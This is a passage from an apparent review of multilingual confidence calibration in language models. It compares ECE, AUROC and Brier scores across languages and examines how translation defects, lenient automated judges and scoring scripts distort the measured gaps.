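| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 2 |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 0 |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 25.8% | 7 |

The Llama 3.1 average shown here is 23.5%, calculated from its 14 rows, rather than the published 23.1%. Every model still has a higher average ECE outside English, but Mistral's difference shrinks from ten points to two, while those for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek remain at ten points or more. The last average may be slightly too favourable, since some of the languages removed could have real calibration problems as well as scoring problems.

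Some models were better calibrated in certain other languages than in English, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5 had a lower ECE in Japanese (6.7%), Chinese (12.5%) and Arabic (14.3%) than in English (15.8%). ECE was also lower than in English for Aya in Japanese and Chinese, DeepSeek in Italian, Mistral in Spanish and French, and Phi-4 in four languages, including Swahili. Of these six models, only Llama 3.1 had its lowest ECE in English.

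### How solid is the Llama result?

The study's most striking comparison involves Llama 3.1, but some of the model's figures conflict. In Chinese, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 41.9% and its accuracy was 23.1%. Underconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the model's accuracy, here 23.1 points, so overconfidence would have to account for at least the other 18.8 points.

But another table in the paper lists the model's average confidence in Chinese as 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones. The average distance between confidence and outcome is therefore

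0.231 × (1 − 0.222) + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.361

ECE cannot exceed this distance, so an ECE of 41.9% is impossible with these confidences. At least one of the tables is wrong, and the Chinese result is not good evidence of overconfidence. Accuracy was also no better than guessing.

The Swahili and Bengali results also look odd. Llama 3.1's average confidence was within one point of its accuracy in both languages, yet its ECE was about 24% in Swahili and 25% in Bengali. ECEs that high would require the model to be far overconfident in some groups of answers and far underconfident in others, by almost equal amounts. This is possible but surprising in Swahili, where confidence averaged 34.2% on right answers and 30.3% on wrong ones. Other ECEs in the table may therefore be too high.

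A safer comparison uses only average confidence and accuracy. The two differed by 2.4 points in English and, ignoring direction, by an average of 7.0 points in the other 14 languages. ECE is always at least as large as this difference. Llama 3.1 was therefore less well calibrated outside English on average, but the gap may be smaller than the one in the published ECEs.

The size of the difference also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Zhou and colleagues repeated the Llama test with 200 questions in each of 14 languages, using two other methods. When they scored the probability the model assigned to each option, ECE was 20.1% in English and 27.0% in other languages, a difference of 6.9 points. When they used the text the model generated, ECE was 6.7% in English and 12.2% in other languages, a difference of 5.5 points. Both differences are much smaller than the original 18.5 points.

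Neither method is clearly better. Both reduced accuracy in English from 61% to about 40%. With generated text, the model's accuracy outside English was 27% and its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Samples of 200 questions inflate ECE more than samples of 1,000.

The number of groups mattered less. With between five and 25 groups, ECE ranged from 3.2% to 6.1% in English and from 17.9% to 23.3% in other languages. A larger model did not remove the problem. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had an average ECE of 23.5% on MMMLU, compared with 22.4% for the small version on the same kind of test.

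### Does the error grow as training text shrinks?

Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's Belebele scores in each language with that language's share of the web pages in Common Crawl. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.59 for the Brier score (where lower is better) and 0.66 for AUROC (where higher is better), so languages with more web pages tended to have better scores. They conclude that the model is better calibrated in these languages.

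Neither score isolates calibration, because the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy and AUROC measures only discrimination. The paper gives no correlation between web share and ECE, but its appendix lists ECE for every language. The table below averages those figures separately for the languages in which each model had low accuracy and those in which it had high accuracy, leaving out English and any language with accuracy below 25%.

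| Model | ECE where accuracy is 25% to 40% | ECE where accuracy is 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.4% (30 varieties) | 9.3% (24 varieties) |
| Qwen2.5 | 22.3% (28 varieties) | 6.4% (26 varieties) |
| Aya | 27.0% (39 varieties) | 12.0% (16 varieties) |

Most of the languages in the low-accuracy groups, such as Wolof, Luo and Tsonga, have little text online, though accuracy in a language is not a direct measure of its share of web text. Qwen2.5 and Aya had much larger calibration errors in the low-accuracy groups, while Llama 3.1, the model behind the published correlations, had smaller errors there.

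Llama 3.1 answered fewer questions correctly in the low-accuracy group, and its confidence was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.79 in the high-accuracy group). Its average Brier score was therefore worse, at 0.215 compared with 0.129. But its ECE was still low in these languages, because its confidence was also low and so stayed close to its accuracy. With 400 questions per language, chance alone could produce an ECE of about 4.4%.

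Removing the six languages with accuracy below 25% makes a large difference for Llama 3.1. In four of them (Armenian, Burmese, Georgian and Khmer), accuracy was 4% or lower and ECE was above 60%. These figures are more likely to reflect a scoring failure than the worst overconfidence in the study, because accuracy that low is far worse than guessing.

Belebele includes Modern Standard Arabic in two scripts, which allows a comparison within one language. Llama 3.1 answered 79.5% of the questions correctly in one version and 29.8% in the other, presumably the one in Latin letters. ECE was 11.8% in the first version and 3.6% in the second, while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.56. ECE alone would therefore make the second version look better, even though the model could barely answer its questions.

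The amount of text available in a language does not explain Llama 3.1's calibration errors on MMMLU either. Zhou and colleagues report an average ECE of 23.0% for six low-resource languages and 21.7% for nine high-resource ones. Without English, the high-resource average rises to 23.8%, slightly worse than the low-resource average.

The script made a larger difference. The published averages are 27.4% for languages in non-Latin scripts and 16.3% for those in the Latin alphabet. The first group mistakenly includes Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet. Moving them to the second group changes the averages to 31.2% and 16.2%. The difference remains without English and the doubtful Chinese result, with averages of 29.1% and 17.7%.

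This fits the earlier finding that XLM-R's errors grew with distance from English, but the pattern does not always hold. Qwen2.5's three lowest errors on MMMLU were in Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. A model's calibration may depend more on which languages its developers focused on than on how much text each language has on the web. These studies cannot test that directly because the developers have not published a full breakdown of their training data by language.

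### Overconfident or underconfident?

The direction of the error also varies between models. Llama 3.1 was mostly underconfident outside English. On MMMLU, its confidence averaged 34.5% across the other 14 languages, while its accuracy was 41.2%.

| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.4 points |
| French | 51.3% | 41.5% | −9.8 points |
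| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −10.6 points |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19.0 points |
| Korean | 42.5% | 31.2% | −11.3 points |
| Arabic | 38.2% | 29.5% | −8.7 points |
| Bengali | 35.2% | 34.6% | −0.6 points |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −0.7 points |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2.0 points |

Underconfidence was greatest in Japanese, Korean and German, which all have plenty of text. It almost disappeared in Bengali and Swahili, and in Yoruba the model was slightly overconfident. The model's confidence was around 30% in most of the languages from German downwards, although its accuracy ranged from 27% to 44%. It was about as confident in Swahili and Yoruba as in Korean and Arabic, but its accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba was low enough to roughly match that confidence.

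Zhou and colleagues report another sign of underconfidence: Llama 3.1 gave less than 50% confidence to 78.8% of its right answers outside English, compared with 25.7% in English. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model with 40% accuracy would give many of its right answers less than 50% confidence.

Part of the underconfidence may come from how the researchers measured confidence. When the probabilities of four options are rescaled to add up to 100%, the highest must be at least 25%. Llama 3.1's average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese, so the rescaling can't have worked as described in these languages. If some of the probability went to tokens other than the four option letters, the model would look less confident in its choice than it was. The researchers did use probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary in a separate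 analysis of its internal layers.

Outside English, Llama 3.1's confidence fell by 24 points and its accuracy by 20. The models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, which had extra training to produce option probabilities, lost only about half as much confidence as accuracy.

Aya was overconfident in English as well as in other languages. On the Belebele questions that Zhou and colleagues used to compare correction methods, its average confidence was 82.5% and its accuracy was 67.8%. This 14.7-point gap accounts for nearly all of its expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.7%. Llama 3.1 was underconfident on the same test, with an average confidence of 58.3% and an accuracy of 68.6%.

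On MMMLU, Aya's average confidence was 76.9% and its accuracy was 48.8%. This 28.1-point gap is larger than the published expected calibration error (ECE) of 24.4%, which is impossible if both were calculated from the same answers. The exact size of the error is unclear, but a discrepancy of a few points would still leave Aya overconfident.

Zhou and colleagues attribute these patterns to the developers' priorities. They think Meta concentrated its later training on English, while Cohere aimed for wide language coverage and paid less attention to caution. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not train versions that differed only in these priorities.

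Qwen2.5 was at least partly overconfident in some low-resource languages. In Lingala on Belebele, its ECE was 32.7% and its accuracy 28.8%, and underconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE higher than the accuracy. Together with Aya's results, this supports the idea that at least some models are more overconfident in languages with little data. Llama 3.1, however, became less confident as it became less accurate.

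### A low error can hide uninformative confidence

Among the languages in which Llama 3.1 did at least as well as guessing, Yoruba had the lowest ECE on MMMLU after English, at 8.2%. Unlike the Chinese result, the Yoruba result is consistent with the model's other scores. But the model's accuracy in Yoruba was close to chance, its confidence was suitably low, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

The Brier skill score measures how much a model's confidence scores improve on a constant forecast of its overall accuracy. In English, the constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.612 × 0.388, or 0.237. Llama 3.1 scored 0.176, which is 26% better. In Yoruba, the constant forecast would score 0.199 and the model scored 0.194, which is only 2% better.

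| Llama 3.1 on MMMLU | Improvement over a constant forecast |
|---|---|
| English | 26% |
| Portuguese, Spanish, French, Italian | 9% to 13% |
| Indonesian, Yoruba, Swahili | 2% to 4% |
| German, Hindi, Bengali, Korean, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese | Worse by 1% to 11% |

In half of the 14 languages, the model's overall accuracy is a better guide to whether an answer is correct than its confidence in that answer. This comparison, which does not use the doubtful ECEs, shows a clearer advantage for English than they do. It also ranks German, a high-resource language, below Yoruba. Llama 3.1's confidence separated right from wrong answers better in German, but its underconfidence there cancelled out the benefit.

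Aya did worse than the constant forecast in all 15 languages, by 3% in English and by 71% in Swahili. Yet its average AUROC outside English was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Llama 3.1. In Korean, the two models had similar ECEs (32.1% and 30.9%), but Aya's AUROC was 0.72 and Llama 3.1's was 0.63. So although Aya's Korean probabilities were far too high, they were more useful than Llama 3.1's for deciding which answers to check first.

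## How much of the measured gap comes from the tests?

Faulty tests account for part of the measured gap between English and other languages, and for most of it on at least one well-known benchmark. Some faults produce impossible scores, like those in the tables by Zhou and colleagues. A garbled translation of an answer option, or an automated judge that is too lenient in one language, can produce wrong scores that look believable.

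### Three languages in one test

In a P(True) test, the question, the answer and the judging instruction can each be in a different language, but most studies change all three together. Yeom and colleagues varied them separately, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They gave ten open-weight models 960 questions from each of three sets, MMMLU, TriviaQA and LSQA. TriviaQA has short-answer trivia questions. The researchers built LSQA from questions about the history, geography, society and celebrities associated with each of the six languages.

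The study asked each model every question in all six languages and requested answers in all six, which gave 36 answers per question. The model then judged each of its answers six times, once with the instruction in each language. In total, the study collected about a million answers and six million confidence scores.

Translating a whole prompt can change calibration by changing the model's answers or its confidence in the same answers. If the answers are fixed and only the judging instruction is translated, accuracy stays the same, so any change in ECE must come from confidence.

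Changing the language of the instruction changed ECE by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three sets, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. ECE averaged between 0.27 and 0.37, so the models were badly calibrated with any instruction. But 0.04 is larger than the difference Zhou and colleagues measured between English and other languages for Qwen3, and it can change which model looks best. When only the instruction switched from English to the other languages, Llama 3.2 3B fell from second to ninth of ten models on ECE.

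Confidence in an individual answer can change much more. One model correctly answered, in French, an English question about the date of the Great Fire of London. Its confidence was 100% when the instruction was in English or French, 18% in Korean, 3% in Japanese and almost zero in Chinese or Hindi. This was the widest range among 109 comparable answers.

On LSQA and TriviaQA, discrimination (AUROC) rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 when the requested answer language matched the language of the question or the instruction. Each effect appeared in at least nine of the ten models. Calibration (ECE) did not clearly improve. On MMMLU, the effects on AUROC were small enough to be due to chance.

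LSQA also separates the language of a question from the culture it concerns. Accuracy was 61% when the question and answer were both in the language of the culture, and 49% when neither was. ECE was almost the same, at 0.264 and 0.270. Questions about Korea had the lowest accuracy, 33%, and their ECE was 0.06 to 0.12 above the average for the other cultures, whether or not the models worked in Korean. Here the subject of a question mattered more for calibration than its language. But Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the questions and the researchers only checked them, so the questions may differ from those people in Korea would ask.

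### How scoring can hide a gap

When Yeom and colleagues marked MMMLU answers by comparing the option letter in each answer with the correct letter, the ten models' accuracy was 0.198 higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. The difference shrank to 0.038 when an automated judge marked the same answers.

The judge was M-Prometheus-14B, a language model trained to grade answers in many languages. The researchers checked its marks by rating a sample of answers themselves, without seeing the judge's output. On MMMLU, the judge accepted 66% of the sampled answers, while the researchers accepted 38%. Letter matching agreed with the researchers about the chosen option 98% of the time.

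The study did not isolate the cause of this leniency, but the grading instructions may have contributed. The judge was instructed to look for the central fact and ignore differences in form, which suits short free-text answers better than four-option multiple choice. For one French question, the model had to identify which statement about the division of embryos was not true. It chose the statement that yolk inhibits division, which is true, but the judge gave this wrong answer full marks. The judge may have graded whether the statement was true and overlooked the "not".

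A lenient judge shrinks gaps between languages because it gives more undeserved credit where there are more wrong answers. If it accepts a share s of right answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones, then

measured gap = true gap × (s + t − 1)

The judge rejected 53% of the answers that reviewers marked wrong, and the published figures imply that it accepted about 97% of those they marked right. These rates give a multiplier of about 0.5, which would reduce a gap of 0.198 to about 0.10. The measured gap was smaller still, so the judge was probably more lenient on Hindi questions than on English ones.

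Scoring errors directly affect measured calibration. If a model's average confidence is 80% in both languages, letter matching would make it look 20 points more overconfident in Hindi than in English. With the judge, the difference would be only four points.

The same judge was too strict with free-text answers requested in Chinese and Hindi. On LSQA, its acceptance rate was 11 percentage points below the reviewers' for Chinese and 14 points below for Hindi, but matched theirs for English. This would make models look more overconfident in Chinese and Hindi. The estimates are rough because they rest on about 50 answers per language.

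*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of automated judging, warns that verdicts change with the language of the prompt and that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages. Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models as judges in their study of confidence, so their results depend on how evenly those models judged across languages.

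### When the translation is wrong

OpenAI, which published MMMLU, says professional translators produced it. Yeom and colleagues audited 24 questions in each of the six languages, or 144 versions, and found major defects in 38. In 23 of these, the answer options no longer matched the originals; for example, some fractions had become dates. The English versions had two major defects, both doubtful answer keys, while Chinese and Hindi had up to ten each. The same audit found one major defect in TriviaQA and one in LSQA. Native speakers who worked on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models correct users' mistakes, also noticed problems in MMMLU.

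A mistranslated answer option can make justified confidence look like overconfidence. Suppose a physics question asks for the quantity that combines speed and direction. Option A is "speed" and option B, the correct answer, is "velocity", but the translator uses the local word for velocity in both. The model picks A with 95% confidence. Its answer is right, but it is marked wrong because the scoring compares only letters and the answer key lists B.

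Suppose a test has 100 questions, and without defects the model would get 80 right with 80% confidence in each answer. If defects cause the scorer to reject every answer to ten of the questions, the model gets credit for 80% of the other 90, or 72. Its confidence is still 80%, so it appears overconfident by eight percentage points, although its calibration has not changed.

Such defects could explain most of the 0.198 gap between English and Hindi. The models got about 63% of the English questions right. If ten of every 24 Hindi questions had defects that reduced the models to guessing, accuracy would fall by about 0.16. Defects that make the scorer reject right answers could lower it even more.

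Typical translation errors have a smaller effect. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine translations of English benchmarks into European languages. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly if its translation contained an error, after controlling for whether the same model had solved the English version. At that rate, defects in ten of 24 questions would explain only about 0.03 of the gap. But this estimate includes minor errors, while the MMMLU audit counted only major ones, so the true effect probably lies between the two figures, and 24 questions are too few to narrow that range. Yeom and colleagues treat 0.198 as an upper limit on the effect of asking in Hindi.

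Some benchmarks have worse flaws. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), reviewers judged less than 10% of a sample of Icelandic MMLU questions to be valid, though the sample was small and the reviewers often disagreed. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that a single translation defect caused scores of 0% in Bengali and Chinese in one round of testing. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each version had missed the defect, and the researchers found it only by reading the questions.

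Translation defects can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes questions whose answer options were translated separately from the question. In a language with grammatical gender, the correct option may then be the only one that agrees with the question's wording, which gives the answer away.

### Answers in the wrong language

Models do not always answer in the language requested. In the sample that Yeom and colleagues reviewed, 61.4% of answers were in the requested language, 15.4% were in a different language, and 9.5% mixed languages. Most of the rest were too short to classify, such as a single option letter. Models complied least often when asked for English, at 34%.

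Models sometimes reply in a language other than the one requested, which can distort comparisons that group results by requested language. If a model is asked an English question and told to answer in Hindi but replies in English, the result still counts as a Hindi answer. On TriviaQA, English questions raised accuracy by 0.117 when the requested answer was in another language. The advantage fell to 0.081 when only answers in the requested language were counted, so replies in English had probably inflated it.

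### Could the whole gap be an artefact?

The best evidence that the measured gap could be due to the tests comes from MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in English and ten other languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) corrected faulty questions and improved the script that extracts the final number from each reply, without changing the models.

| Accuracy, original → corrected | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
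|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 99.6% | 80.0% → 98.4% | 94.4% → 99.2% | 95.2% → 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% → 100% | 86.8% → 98.0% | 45.2% → 91.2% | 86.4% → 91.6% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 97.6% → 99.6% | 84.4% → 97.6% | 82.4% → 94.8% | 75.6% → 81.2% |

Much of the French gap came from punctuation. Models answering in French could write two thousand as "2.000", which the old answer-extraction program read as 2. In Bengali, Google's Gemma models often wrote their answers in Bengali digits, and the program marked them wrong. Better extraction alone raised Gemma 3 27B's measured accuracy in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%.

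The same problem could affect calibration studies. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 on MGSM. Its accuracy was lowest in Bengali, at 18%, and its ECE there was above 65%. If their script did not recognise Bengali digits, part of that apparent overconfidence came from the scoring.

However, Peter and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, and the gap disappeared only for the strongest models. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, was still 18 points less accurate in Swahili than in English. Strong models also get almost every problem right, which leaves little room for a gap. The repair method may also have favoured the models, because the researchers looked for bad translations mainly among questions that most strong models had failed, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again.

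Translations by language models may be unusually easy for language models. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* tested this by giving its 25 models the same questions in a human translation and in a new translation by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the new translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.1%, compared with 91.2% in English. Overconfidence fell from 3.6 points to 1.4, averaged over the ten languages.

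This result has two possible explanations. The human translations may contain mistakes, which would make part of the gap an artefact. Or the model's translations may keep the structure of the English original, which would make them easier than text written by a native speaker and hide a real gap that the human translations show. The paper favours the second explanation but does not test it directly. Both probably contribute, since audits have found mistakes in human translations.

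Even so, translation cannot explain why some models do much worse than others on the same translated questions. In Tamil, the eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy relative to English, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Overconfidence grew by 5.3 points in the Qwen3.8 group and by 1.5 in the models built on Google's Gemma 4.

Most translation defects lower measured accuracy, which makes a model look more overconfident. They are therefore unlikely to have caused the underconfidence that Llama 3.1 showed in Japanese, Korean and German, and may have hidden some of it.

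TriviaQA provides another check, because its translations had almost no major defects. Among answers in the requested language, English questions still raised accuracy by 0.152 when the answer was also in English. Part of this may come from scoring, since the judge had lists of alternative correct answers only in English. The accuracy gap on this test is still fairly convincing, but there is little sign of a large calibration gap. In the full results, ECE was 0.303 for questions in other languages with English answers requested, and no higher than 0.288 for any other combination.

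### What each study checked

Yeom and colleagues' most secure finding is the effect of the judging language, because they compared confidence in identical answers. Matching languages still improved discrimination when they removed unclear judge verdicts or answers in the wrong language. The accuracy gap between English and Hindi also remained after similar checks, but the translation defects make its size uncertain.

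Other studies made some of these checks, but none of those compared here covers everything.

| Study | Translation | Scoring | Natively sourced questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | Audited a sample | Letter matching, or a judge checked against people | None; LSQA is about local cultures, but a model wrote it |
| *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* | Compared human and model translations | Highest-probability option | Some, but not in comparisons with English |
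| Zhou and colleagues | Used benchmarks described as human-translated | Option probabilities, plus two other methods on a smaller sample | None |
| Peter and colleagues | Corrected faulty questions | Number extraction adapted to each language | None; did not measure confidence |

*MSQA* (2026) consists of factual questions sourced natively from many languages and cultures. Such questions avoid translation defects, but they may be harder in some languages than in others.

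The results on judging language also have a narrow scope. Yeom and colleagues tested only models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and no large closed ones, with one prompt template per benchmark. They measured confidence only with P(True), which can be sensitive to prompt format. When they switched Qwen3 8B's prompt to its reasoning-mode format, without letting it write out any reasoning, its median confidence in the same LSQA answers fell from 100% to 52%. ECE improved from 0.236 to 0.143, but AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.57, close to chance.

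The researchers also kept the words "True" and "False" in English in every version of the instruction, because most of the models split the translated words into several tokens. The probability of the first token would then often have covered only a letter or a syllable. But a Hindi instruction that requires an English word mixes two languages, and some of the measured effect may come from that mixture. Stated confidence avoids this problem because the model can write a number in any language.

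## Does stated confidence track accuracy across languages?

Stated confidence tracks accuracy only loosely across languages. When a model is less accurate in a language, its stated confidence usually falls by much less than its accuracy, so it becomes more overconfident. Stated confidence can still help separate better answers from worse ones. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, although stated confidence matters most for closed models, which often provide no other measure of confidence.

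### Asking a model for its confidence

Researchers ask for confidence in different ways, and the choice affects the result. Kyriakou and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 100, in the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 9, then averaged the nine digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model assigns 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9, its score is 8.4, but a user would most likely see an 8. This method needs token probabilities, so users of many closed models can't reproduce it.

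In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence. Its confidence scores became much more useful when they forced it to reason at length before answering, even on simple factual questions. They hypothesize that long reasoning lets the model explore the different answers it might give, much as drawing many samples does.

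Stated confidence can differ from answer probability even when both work as intended. If two synonyms fit equally well in a Hindi translation, a model may give each a probability of 45%, yet reasonably state 95% confidence that the word it chose is correct. But a model may also write "95%" by default, as Qwen3-32B did in the sentiment test described earlier.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared the two kinds of confidence on the same translations and found little or no correlation between them. Results for one kind therefore may not hold for the other. For example, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* found that confidence falls about half as much as accuracy outside English, but that finding covers only option probabilities.

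### Confident wording in GPT-3.5

In *Confidently Wrong*, an early multilingual test, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) judged confidence by the wording of answers instead of by numbers. They asked text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 1,000 TriviaQA questions in six languages. They translated the questions with Google Translate, and a native speaker of each language corrected the translations. The same person then marked each answer as right or wrong and recorded whether it sounded confident, expressed doubt or admitted ignorance.

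| Language | Right answers | Confidently worded answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.1% | 99.0% |
| German | 77.7% | 99.0% |
| Dutch | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Spanish | 70.0% | 97.9% |
| Hindi | 13.0% | 100% |
| Amharic | 0.5% | 27.8% |

The figure for Amharic is low because the other 72% of the answers were unintelligible. None of the readable ones expressed doubt. OpenAI's published list of GPT-3's training languages did not include Amharic, so the model may have seen very little of it.

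The model almost never expressed doubt in any language. It did so in 1.0% of its English answers, 0.6% of its German ones and 0.5% of its Dutch ones, and never in Spanish or Hindi. Even if all the doubtful English answers were wrong, the model worded at least 94% of its wrong English answers confidently. Its wording was nearly useless for spotting errors in English too, but the consequences were much worse in Hindi, where 87% of the answers were wrong.

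The model's token probabilities contained some information about accuracy that its wording did not. In every language except Hindi, Krause and colleagues found a weak to moderate correlation between how predictable an answer was to the model and whether it was right. The Amharic correlation is unreliable because the model got fewer than ten answers right in that language.

The study had only one annotator per language, so the researchers could not measure how consistently people judged confident wording. That hardly affects the main result, because the shares were so close to 100%. A bigger limitation is that the researchers never asked the model how confident it was. A model that writes every answer in the same assured tone might still give a lower confidence number if asked.

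Newer models can have a similar problem with wording. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on stories that called for either a certain or an uncertain reply. In both Chinese and Italian, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the reply should have been certain. When it should have been uncertain, accuracy was 44% in one language and 64% in the other. Adjusting internal features that the researchers had linked to uncertainty in English raised these figures to 57% and 71%, so the model's internal signal for uncertainty seems to be partly shared across the three languages.

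### Four measures of confidence on one model

Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.1's stated confidence, the 1-to-9 score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with three other measures. These were the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reply, the average gap between the two most likely tokens at each step, and P(True). The model wrote its own answers in both tests, MKQA (short factual questions that people translated from English) and MGSM (the school maths problems described earlier).

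| ECE | MKQA, English | MKQA, other languages | MGSM, English | MGSM, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 13.5% | 33.9% | 18.9% | 42.9% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 10.6% | 34.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| P(True) | 19.2% | 31.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| Stated confidence | 26.9% | 41.1% | 12.8% | 23.8% |

On MKQA, stated confidence had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four confidence measures, in English and in the other languages. On MGSM, it was better calibrated than either measure based on token probabilities. This is probably because most tokens in a worked solution are routine words and repeated numbers, which get high probabilities even when the solution is wrong.

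The results for individual languages suggest how far stated confidence fell. Expected calibration error (ECE) is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence cannot have exceeded accuracy plus ECE. The two are equal if the model was not underconfident in any group of answers.

| Stated confidence | MKQA accuracy | MKQA ECE | Sum | MGSM accuracy | MGSM ECE | Sum |
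|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0% | 26.9% | 78.9% | 65.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| German | 43.0% | 31.2% | 74.2% | 51.6% | 21.7% | 73.3% |
| Spanish | 42.8% | 31.0% | 73.8% | 56.4% | 16.3% | 72.7% |
| French | 43.2% | 32.3% | 75.5% | 44.8% | 24.4% | 69.2% |
| Russian | 26.4% | 49.0% | 75.4% | 47.2% | 19.2% | 66.4% |
| Japanese | 18.4% | 55.7% | 74.1% | 44.0% | 25.6% | 69.6% |
| Thai | 24.0% | 47.2% | 71.2% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 65.2% |
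| Bengali | – | – | – | 14.0% | 30.4% | 44.4% |

On MKQA, the sums are between 71% and 79% in every language, although accuracy ranges from 18% to 52%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about five points lower outside English, roughly a quarter of the 19-point drop in accuracy. On MGSM, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, with the largest drop in Bengali.

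Overconfidence is likely in every language, but not certain. In Russian, Japanese and Thai on MKQA, and in Bengali on MGSM, ECE is higher than accuracy, so at least part of the calibration error must be overconfidence. For the other languages, the published figures don't show whether the error comes from overconfidence or underconfidence.

Small differences between single languages may also be due to chance, because MKQA had 500 questions per language and MGSM had 250. When confidence is nearly constant, ECE varies by chance about as much as accuracy does, so two languages could differ by about six points on MKQA, or nine on MGSM, without any real difference in calibration. These limits are slightly too wide because every language had the same questions. German, Spanish and French have higher ECEs than English on MKQA, but each of these differences could still be due to chance. The differences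 for Russian, Thai and Japanese are 20 to 29 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

Scoring errors may account for part of the remaining gap. The MKQA script accepted an answer only if it contained a listed correct answer or was contained in one, so it could miss alternative spellings of a name in Japanese. Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models to mark Llama 3.1's answers to a larger selection of MKQA questions and also found a steep fall in accuracy, from 38% in English to 14% in Japanese. But when native speakers checked the marks, almost all the marking errors in Japanese were correct answers that the judge had rejected. The fall in accuracy and the overconfidence are probably both real but somewhat exaggerated. On MGSM, answers in Bengali digits could cause the same problem.

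### Why P(True) shows almost no gap in maths

P(True) had nearly the same ECE in English and other languages on MGSM. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to their instruction, which asked in English whether the proposed answer was correct. They argue that the model responded mainly to this question and hardly at all to the answer's content.

The paper's own figures contradict the explanation that the model ignored the answers. If it had, its confidence would have stayed about the same while accuracy fell from 65.6% in English to 14.0% in Bengali, and ECE would have changed sharply, but it was 11.0% in English and 12.2% in Bengali. Since average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, it was at least 54.6% in English and at most 26.2% in Bengali, a fall of at least 28 points.

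The English instruction also doesn't explain the other results. P(True) had a 12.5-point gap on MKQA. The question that Zhou and colleagues print for stated confidence is also in English, yet stated confidence had an 11-point gap on MGSM. A simpler possibility is that the model detected that its Bengali solutions were poor. But its confidence may have fallen equally for all of them, which would not help anyone find the few correct ones. Zhou and colleagues list accuracy and ECE for the four measures in each language, but not AUROC, which would show whether confidence was higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones.

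### Inflated numbers can still rank answers

Kyriakou and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination for Qwen3 8B. The next table shows their results on MKQA, where the model answered 18% of the questions correctly in Spanish, 13% in Russian and 12% in Japanese.

| | ECE in Spanish, Russian, Japanese | AUROC in Spanish, Russian, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 59%, 61%, 72% | 0.75, 0.72, 0.67 |
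| Token probability | 61%, 62%, 56% | 0.81, 0.79, 0.81 |
| P(True) | 19%, 12%, 13% | 0.30, 0.43, 0.60 |

The ECEs for stated confidence are several times the model's accuracy, so the model was extremely overconfident. In Japanese, only 12% of its answers were right, but its average confidence must have been at least 60%. Sorting answers by stated confidence would still help a user decide which to check first, since the AUROCs were between 0.67 and 0.75.

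Token probability ranked the MKQA answers better than stated confidence did, particularly in Japanese. The two were about equal on a second test, which used exam questions without their answer options. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 or 0.73 in all three languages, and token probability had one between 0.70 and 0.75.

P(True) has by far the lowest ECE in the table, and Kyriakou and colleagues describe it as well calibrated, but the low ECE doesn't show that its confidence is useful. Its ECE and Brier score are both within one point of the model's accuracy in each language, which is what happens when confidence is close to zero for every answer.

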